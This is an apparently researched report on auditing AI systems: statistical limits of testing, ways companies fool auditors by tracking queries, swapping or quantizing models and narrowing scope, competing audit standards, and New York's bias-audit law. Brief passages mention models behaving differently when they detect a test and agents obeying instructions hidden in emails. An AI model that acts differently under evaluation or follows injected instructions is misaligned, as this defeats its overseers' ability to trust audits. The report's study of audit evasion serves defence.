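| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 500 hours |
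| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 5,000 hours |

The last row amounts to about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Software can judge answers much faster, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, the auditor would have about 300 false alarms to read. A model that failed once in 100,000 answers would produce only about three real failures.

Such low rates matter because popular models answer so many questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A model that fails once in 100,000 answers and answers ten million questions a day would fail about 100 times a day. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In that study, about 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish, against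 almost none of those from Google's Gemma, so counting gibberish as a safety failure would raise GPT-OSS's failure rate much more than Gemma's.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Some life-critical systems must fail no more than once in ten million missions, or even once in a billion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back on their argument that engineers often cannot demonstrate such reliability before a system goes into operation. They had considered evidence besides testing, such as backup components and good engineering practice, and found that each kind ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

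*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that critics of safety benchmarks go too far. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% if a model passes every prompt, but it is far too small to test for rare harms. Suppose a developer says it has halved a model's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The unimproved model would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts and the improved one a 77% chance, so a pass on every prompt hardly supports the developer's claim.

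Kaur also shows that skilled testers can get more evidence from far fewer trials. If a red team breaks into 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about the halved failure rate. If the red team broke into safe and dangerous models equally often, an unsuccessful attempt would provide no evidence. These success rates are made up for illustration, and an auditor would rarely know the real ones. Measuring them would mean testing the red team on models whose dangers are already understood.

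### When the tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and representative of the situations that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one question are much closer to one trial than to 300. The same is true of 300 attempts at one task, if the aim is to learn about other tasks.

Published results don't always include the information an auditor needs to calculate a statistical bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected reports of zero or almost zero failures or successes. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An auditor can't put any of these counts directly into the formula for a bound. Some reports give 0% without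 the number of trials, or without indicating whether the figure was rounded, so an auditor can't calculate even a rough bound. The paper covers one report from each developer, so it does not show how common these faults are.

Testing on the wrong examples is a more serious error, because more tests of the same kind don't correct it. Suppose a hiring tool handles typed CVs perfectly but wrongly rejects 40% of scanned ones, and 5% of applicants send scans. The tool then wrongly rejects 2% of all applicants. A random sample of 300 applicants would have only about a one in 400 chance of missing the problem. But if the auditor tests only typed CVs, the tool will pass every test, whether there are 300 or 300,000. The results would be valid only for typed CVs.

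Some people who use a general-purpose model try to make it fail. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will keep using it, so a low average failure rate on ordinary questions offers little protection. Sampling real conversations lets an auditor reasonably estimate how often a model gives bad medical advice, but not how well it would resist a determined attacker.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. The researchers estimate the probability of an unwanted answer to each test question, then use the highest probabilities to forecast how bad the worst cases will be among many more questions. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but it assumes that future questions will resemble those in the test. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release.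 They hope, but have not shown in general, that past questions are a good guide to future ones for many risks.

How auditors check answers matters as much as which questions they ask. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If an AI auditor's scoring software misses half of all harmful answers, 300 tests in which it finds none rule out only harmful-answer rates above 2%.

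Agents also complicate audits because they carry out long tasks by taking many actions. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 100-step task would have a 63% chance of at least one. A good record on single steps may therefore be weak evidence about whole tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that auditors can use a clean record to bound the risk of a long series of actions only if they also have a model of the losses failures cause. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Kaur notes, which would mislead an auditor even if the company were honest.

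### Passing an audit dishonestly

A company can pass an audit it should fail without forging any records. The simplest way is to narrow the scope, for instance by offering its best system for examination and declaring the others irrelevant or too sensitive. This deliberate portfolio blindness is hard to prove, because scope limits often have honest reasons, as some did in the pymetrics audit.

The company can also recognise the auditor's questions and answer those differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators'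 searches then made the problem look smaller than it was.

A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between their pass rates is one percentage point above the permitted maximum. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company needs to change only two of the 400. The auditor could include "canaries", questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they asked them earlier as an ordinary user. But with five canaries among the 400 questions, the auditor would catch an altered answer only about 2.5% of the time.

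Godinot, Azogagh and their co-authors propose hiding the auditor's questions in a larger pool. The company must answer, say, 2,000 questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then looks up 400 of them using a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones. To hide the same gap across the whole pool, the company must change at least ten answers, and more to be safe, because it can't know which 400 the auditor will draw. In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. The chance stayed very small on a hate-speech dataset in which the smallest group made up 8% of the pool.

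The scheme assumes that a regulator can make the company take part and that the company alters individual answers from its real model. If the company answered the whole pool with a fairer model that its customers never use, only the canaries could expose it.

### What the auditor needs to know beforehand

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives its users one model and shows the auditor another. The paper assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the audit questions at once and knows what they are. The auditor's defence is a set of examples with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter ought to allow. The auditor checks whether the company's answers treat two groups alike and whether they are accurate enough to be believable. A company that changes answers to look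 fair will often introduce errors, which may reveal the deception.

The examples must stay private, because a company that knows which sets of answers the auditor would believe can choose one that is also fair and pass both checks. The proof requires only that such a set exists. A company can therefore always fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset if it knows which dataset the auditor uses.

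Private examples help auditors, but they don't always stop a company from hiding unfairness. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and census records from Minnesota, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups when the audit used 100 questions. Asking as many as 5,000 questions solved the problem for one task, judging whether a person in a photograph is smiling, because unmanipulated models perform so similarly at it that altered answers stand out. On the other tasks, the company could still hide some unfairness however many questions the auditor asked. The method also fails completely if the private examples show no gap between the groups, because making the answers fairer then never takes them further from the examples.

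Hiring is probably one of the difficult cases. An auditor can say which photographs show a smile, but few people would agree on which of 400 applicants deserved an interview. Tools built in good faith would disagree about many of them, so a rigged one would be hard to detect.

A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree, and answers every question with its real model. It may later switch to another model of the same type, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. Otherwise the auditor could catch the switch by asking them again. The researchers calculate how much the gap between two groups' pass rates could change after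 the switch.

Their main theorem covers models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. With such a model, the answers an auditor has seen place no limit on the ones they haven't. The difference between two groups' pass rates can still move by as much as 2 − (a + b), where a and b are the shares of each group that the auditor tested. If the auditor tests 10% of each group, this comes to 1.8, out of a maximum of 2 for a tool that switches from passing every man and no women to the reverse. The formula depends on the share of each group tested, not on which people the auditor picked, so no clever choice of questions can do better than a random one.

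The result applies to yes-or-no decisions about two groups when the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. A random sample still measures the model reasonably well on the day of the audit, but it can't guarantee how the model will behave later.

In practice, the companies most likely to behave honestly may also be the easiest to audit. In tests on three datasets, the most accurate types of model were mostly not the most flexible. But a company could usually switch to the type that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Godinot, Le Merrer and their co-authors conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require companies to supply mathematical certificates of fairness. A simpler remedy, which their set-up leaves out, is for the auditor to return with new questions, since a second random sample would expose a large change.

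### Detecting a swapped model

An auditor who suspects a swap needs a way to tell whether two services run the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem from a customer's side. Many companies sell access to models that others developed, and they can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. The researchers assume that the customer can send questions to the service and has a trustworthy copy of the promised model for comparison.

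It is fairly easy to notice when a provider swaps in a very different model. In earlier research, software that classifies text by its style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues tried such software on a subtler swap, in which the provider cuts running costs by storing the same model's weights at lower numerical precision. The software did no better than chance. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because the answers gave at most the model's family and developer, and a provider can instruct a model to use another name.

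They also tried a statistical test that compares many answers from the service with many from the trusted copy. For smaller models, it detected the low-precision version less than 20% of the time. It worked better for larger models, unless the provider mixed the two versions. When only one answer in five came from the low-precision version, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest one. A provider that recognised well-known test questions could send those to the real model and everything else to the low-precision version.

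The probabilities a model assigns to each word give stronger evidence because they are very sensitive to changes in the weights. However, they also vary slightly with the hardware and software that run the model, and a provider can decline to reveal them. Cai and colleagues think secure enclaves are the most robust solution. In their trial, an enclave cut a busy server's text output by less than 3% but slowed a server with a single user by about 15%. The customer must then trust the chip manufacturer, and the provider must agree to use enclaves.

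Newer tests may do better. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a service with a "fingerprint" of the promised model, and tests the method on 16 models, including closed ones from the Claude and GPT families. But the fingerprint must come from a source the auditor trusts. When the auditee is the developer, nobody else has a copy of the model, so the auditor can take a fingerprint during the audit and compare it with the public product later, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-2. The comparison works best if the auditor uses an ordinary customer account, so that the developer can't tell which questions are part of the check.

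## What AI systems are audited against

An auditor who has the right model and honest answers from it still needs a standard to judge them against. Investors can compare two companies' accounts because both companies prepare them under the same rules. AI has few such rules, so two auditors can examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### One tool, two verdicts

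For one of its two jobs, the hypothetical hiring tool passed 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, which fails the four-fifths rule. But US courts have often used a different test, based on whether chance could easily explain the gap. The auditor divides the difference between the two pass rates by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/w)), where p is the overall pass rate and m and w are the numbers of men and women. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations only about 5% of the time. Here p is 0.34, the standard deviation is 0.067 and the gap is 0.12, or 1.8 standard deviations, so the tool passes this test. At a very large employer, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and fail this test.

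| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Four-fifths rule | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70, fails | 1.8, passes |
| A large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96, passes | 2.8, fails |

If one vendor's auditor uses the four-fifths rule and a competitor's auditor uses a different test, an employer who reads that both tools passed cannot tell from this which one treats women better.

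The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 lets auditors use two kinds of criteria, as Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. "Established" criteria are issued by a recognised body, and the auditor may presume they are suitable. If criteria are instead developed for a particular job, the auditor has to judge their suitability. Most criteria for AI are still of this second kind. When firms began auditing large online platforms under EU law, they coped with questions about procedure but found hardly any criteria for how the algorithms should behave, so each firm developed its own from the wording of the law. Brown runs BABL AI, which sells audits, but he is describing a weakness in his own industry.

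He adds that auditors have not settled some basic questions about systems whose output varies from run to run, such as how many runs a sample needs.

### Processes, results and promises

A management-process standard describes how a company should run its work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A performance threshold is a level that a measured result must reach. An auditor can also hold a company to its own published promises, such as a hiring vendor's statement that it tests every model for bias or a frontier developer's safety framework.

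The same tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the hiring vendor has promised that each model will pass the four-fifths rule, with all jobs pooled, before release.

| Criterion | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Management-process standard | A bias policy, a named manager in charge and a record of every test | Pass |
| Four-fifths rule for each job | A ratio of 0.70 for Job A | Fail |
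| The vendor's own promise | A pooled ratio of 0.97 before release | Pass |

A two-person start-up with no paperwork and a tool that passed men and women equally would fail the process standard and meet the threshold.

Brown's claim that an audit of a management system will not catch a biased hiring model is a little too strong. An auditor who read the test records might well notice that the vendor had pooled its jobs, but a typical process standard would not require the auditor to call that a failure.

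A company audited against its own promises chooses the standard it has to meet. These audits may reward vagueness, because a promise only to "consider" a risk is much harder to break than a commitment to particular tests and limits. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence making a similar complaint about testing. When companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", she said, the results may be biased and are hard to standardise. On the other hand, a company can't complain that its own promise is unfair or doesn't suit its product, and for many risks from frontier models there is little else to audit against.

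Developers tend to favour this approach. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or supplement the work of developers' internal teams, "where appropriate". OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal law, published in June 2026, would have large developers hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with safety requirements, including whether they had implemented their own frameworks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that such an audit would not test whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. It also wouldn't assess whether the framework itself was adequate, which would require criteria from somewhere other than the developer.

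### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. An auditor checks whether the company has defined which AI work its management system covers, adopted a policy, put someone in charge, assessed the risks and the likely effects on people, and corrected the problems its own reviews found. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and event logs. A company can leave out controls it considers irrelevant, but must explain why in a "statement of applicability".

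At the hiring vendor, the auditor might ask to see the assessment of how the tool could affect applicants, check that a manager approved it, and follow one applicant's complaint to its resolution. The auditor would not normally calculate pass rates. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Customers should read the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate, because the vendor's management system may not cover the product they are buying.

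ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. It covers what their staff need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which among other things stops a certifier from auditing a system it recently helped the client design.

A national accreditation body then checks the certifiers, partly by watching them work. In Britain this is UKAS, whose first group of accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 included Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 organisations were applying in 2025. But accreditation is generally voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can sell a certificate that looks much the same.

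This is the most developed system of checks on AI auditors. It gives some assurance that the certifier is competent and impartial, but the certifier still examines the company's management rather than the behaviour of its models.

### The NIST framework

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

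The framework doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use or what result is acceptable. A vendor that found a ratio of 0.70 and recorded it would have achieved that outcome, although the "manage" function calls for acting on the finding. This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank use the same document, but makes it a poor basis for a pass-or-fail judgment. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework has no direct route to certification. An auditor can still turn the outcomes into a checklist. A company's statement that it is "aligned with NIST" is usually only its own claim, unless an auditor's report names the outcomes checked and the evidence for each.

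### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised European standards are supposed to explain what this and other broad terms mean in practice. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

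In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Brown wrote in May 2026 that the standards bodies were still working on standards for technical claims about AI systems, which would take time.

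ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply replace the unfinished European standards. It gives a company much freedom to weigh risks against its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate standard for quality management. Once all the European standards are available, an auditor of a hiring tool should be able to check features of the tool itself, such as its logs, its declared accuracy and whether a recruiter can overrule it. Until then, auditors have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, and they may disagree.

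### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Companies that buy software in the United States often ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report. A licensed accountant assesses the vendor's controls over its information systems against criteria from the accountants' body, the AICPA. The assessment always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant might check that the vendor promptly disabled the passwords of employees who left in May.

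An AI agent can cause trouble that such a check would miss. An agent with a valid password and proper permissions may still obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 to address such risks. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An audit firm collects evidence that the controls exist, from sources such as code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent to see how it behaves. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) mentions thousands of test scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. This frequent testing is an advantage over an annual certificate because vendors often change their models.

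In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The combination is sensible because SOC 2 covers the company's ordinary controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. Some vendors had already combined them. Fieldguide, for example, held an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report by May.

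The descriptions "comprehensive" and "independent" are both questionable. The standard does not define "AI agent", and vendors choose which products to submit and which tools and data the audit covers. This makes portfolio blindness easy. Zeltser also warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

As for independence, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC's staff also find gaps in a vendor's controls and help to fix them. ISO's rules bar a certifier from doing that for a company it is about to certify. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a fair point,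 but it applies only to losses that AIUC's policies cover. The AICPA's members work under professional rules that a start-up lacks, but it is unclear whether the partnership takes over any of AIUC's jobs.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported the start of the consultation in October, and comments are open until 15 January 2027. KPMG, which sells SOC 2 examinations, expects the new criteria to cover AI.

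### Standards for the auditors

Even a good standard is of little use if the auditor doesn't understand the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for turning it into a profession.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) followed that September. It considers three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. The roadmap describes the first as the most promising in the near term, according to BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*. The plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with certification or registration to come later, according to PwC. The government also set aside £11 million for new testing methods and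 tools. PwC and BABL AI both sell assurance and stand to gain from a larger market.

By June 2026 the government had divided up the work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, would lead work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute would work on measurement. techUK itself would lead an industry advisory group. Starting with people is practical because training can begin before anyone has agreed on tests, but certified auditors must still invent a test for any system that lacks an agreed one.

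The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness when they assess frontier models. These conditions are set out in its AEF-1 standard and its later open letter on embedded evaluators. Readers can use them to judge whether an evaluator was free to report a failure, but they do not define what result would count as a failure.

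Individual auditors can also buy qualifications, and several organisations are competing to supply them. The table shows who stands behind each scheme.

| Scheme | Who has to meet it | Who runs it | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies | UKAS and its counterparts abroad | Charges certifiers, but does not audit AI companies |
| UK roadmap | Individual auditors first | Government, with BCS and techUK | BCS sells professional certification, and techUK's members include AI companies |
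| AIUC-1 auditor accreditation | Audit firms | AIUC | Sells certificates and insurance |
| AI Evaluator Forum conditions | Evaluators and the developers they test | Evaluation organisations | Members do the work |
| AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification | Individual auditors | BABL AI | Sells audits and training |
| AAIA and AIGP | Auditors and governance staff | ISACA and IAPP, two professional associations | Sell exams and training |
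| Code of conduct, in development | Algorithmic auditors | International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Represents auditors |

The people who do the work write most of the rules, and they probably know best what it requires. But they also have reasons to write rules that they already meet and that keep competitors out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by Brown, wants a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Some firms sell several kinds of review. BSI audits companies for AIUC-1 and certifies them under ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba, which has provisional AIUC-1 accreditation, promotes the overlap between the two as a way for clients to reuse their controls. Reusing evidence saves the client money, but if the firm misjudges a control, the mistake can appear in both reports.

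ForHumanity, a charity that provides audit services, told NTIA that certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability would give auditors a reason to be strict, though it might also drive small firms out of the market. NTIA suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality, with or without credentials. In the hiring example, a sentence in each report describing the test would show that the two auditors had used different ones, which their qualifications would not.

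### Whether to standardise now

Disagreement about timing is greatest for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release, once the centre had the staff and expertise. Khan objects that the blueprint depends on tests that do not exist. She says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, recursive self-improvement (in which AI speeds up its own development), or even the ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

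Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing methods later, together with the developers it was measuring. Khan sees two dangers in this. Congress might cancel working state laws several years before the federal tests were ready. Developers would also help to decide what counts as dangerous, because whoever designs a benchmark largely determines the meaning of a law that relies on it. As a precedent, she cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents to the government. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

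Khan thinks developers could start publishing comparable reports soon because templates exist. She accepts that CAISI will need the developers' expertise, but she wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

Others think standards mature only through use. Zeltser, who has written about security certifications since the days of SOC 2's predecessor, says that each new one settles over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and customers ask harder questions. Brown points out that environmental, cybersecurity and sustainability assurance also had to develop their methods. OpenAI's blueprint similarly argues for institutions that experiment and update their standards as evidence comes in. Waiting also has a drawback, since AI already gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply,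 as Brundage and colleagues observe.

Government testers are still working out fairly basic questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links ten governments' AI bodies, has refocused on the science behind evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's members have discussed how much of a test to publish and what to test first when time is short. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. Testers can learn a lot about such questions by running tests, which supports Zeltser's view, but they are still asking them, which supports Khan's.

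Using a standard reveals its faults, but somebody with authority over it has to fix them. US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, and hiring vendors still quote it even though decades of use have made its faults well known. To change a binding US rule, an agency would normally have to publish the proposed change, take comments and give reasons. Khan values that process as a protection against industry influence, but it is slow compared with the pace of new models.

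Standardising how tests are reported before setting pass marks would help. Testers could agree now to state which version of a model they examined, how many attempts they made, whether the safeguards were on and what access they had. They could do this without agreeing on how much help with a virus is too much, and later researchers could then compare results and work out sensible limits. Zeltser's experience comes mainly from voluntary certificates, which customers can ignore if the certificates prove poor. A poor pass mark in a statute is harder to ignore, and a developer that met it could cite the law as proof that its model was safe.

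## What mandatory audits have achieved in New York and Europe

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get an independent "bias audit" every year, post a summary on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark for the audit. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The European Union now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and its AI Act will add checks on hiring tools and other high-risk systems.

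### What a New York bias audit measures

The audit consists mostly of calculating an "impact ratio", which divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. This fails the four-fifths rule, but an employer that publishes the figure has complied with Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

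Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

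Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. (Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union.) Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The researchers also found serious problems with the data. The law lets an auditor pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

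If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", which the law barely defines. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually be similar for every group, whatever the tool does.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for far more applicants than it was known for. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and the race or sex of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

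Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90 and comfortably above 0.8, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 150, or 0.24, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43. In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme case. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

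### Few employers post an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted the notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers may send the notice to applicants privately, so these counts don't measure compliance across the city. They do show that an applicant would rarely find either document. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

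The audits that employers post may be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one low ratio in just over half of audits, partly because an audit can contain dozens of ratios. For a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, some of whom said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

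This can be a rational decision. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while federal regulators or rejected applicants could use a poor ratio on a public website to help bring a much more expensive case. Before the students began their search, one employer removed a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

### How employers escape the law

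Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight therefore needs no audit, but would need one for the same tool if it gave the score slightly more weight. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, an article from a law firm that represents employers, also says that companies can properly claim they are not covered if human managers play the predominant role. State legislators have proposed bills to close this gap.

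Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. If an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot know whether it is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has concluded that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers in the sample, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

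This discretion weakened the law more than any fault in the calculation did. It also makes the law's effect on discrimination impossible to measure, because nobody knows how many employers use these tools or how the unpublished results compare with the published ones. If every employer had to state in a public register whether it uses automated hiring software, and explain any exemption it claims, the exemptions would at least be visible.

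### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints, which applicants who never see a notice are unlikely to make. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

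Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The 32 companies all came from lists of employers known to have published an audit. The city therefore missed most of the apparent problems even at companies that had made their audits public, and this check could not detect companies that had failed to publish a required audit.

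The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, use the city's technology experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search for violations beyond those reported in complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged.

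The department's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In a November note to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

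### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

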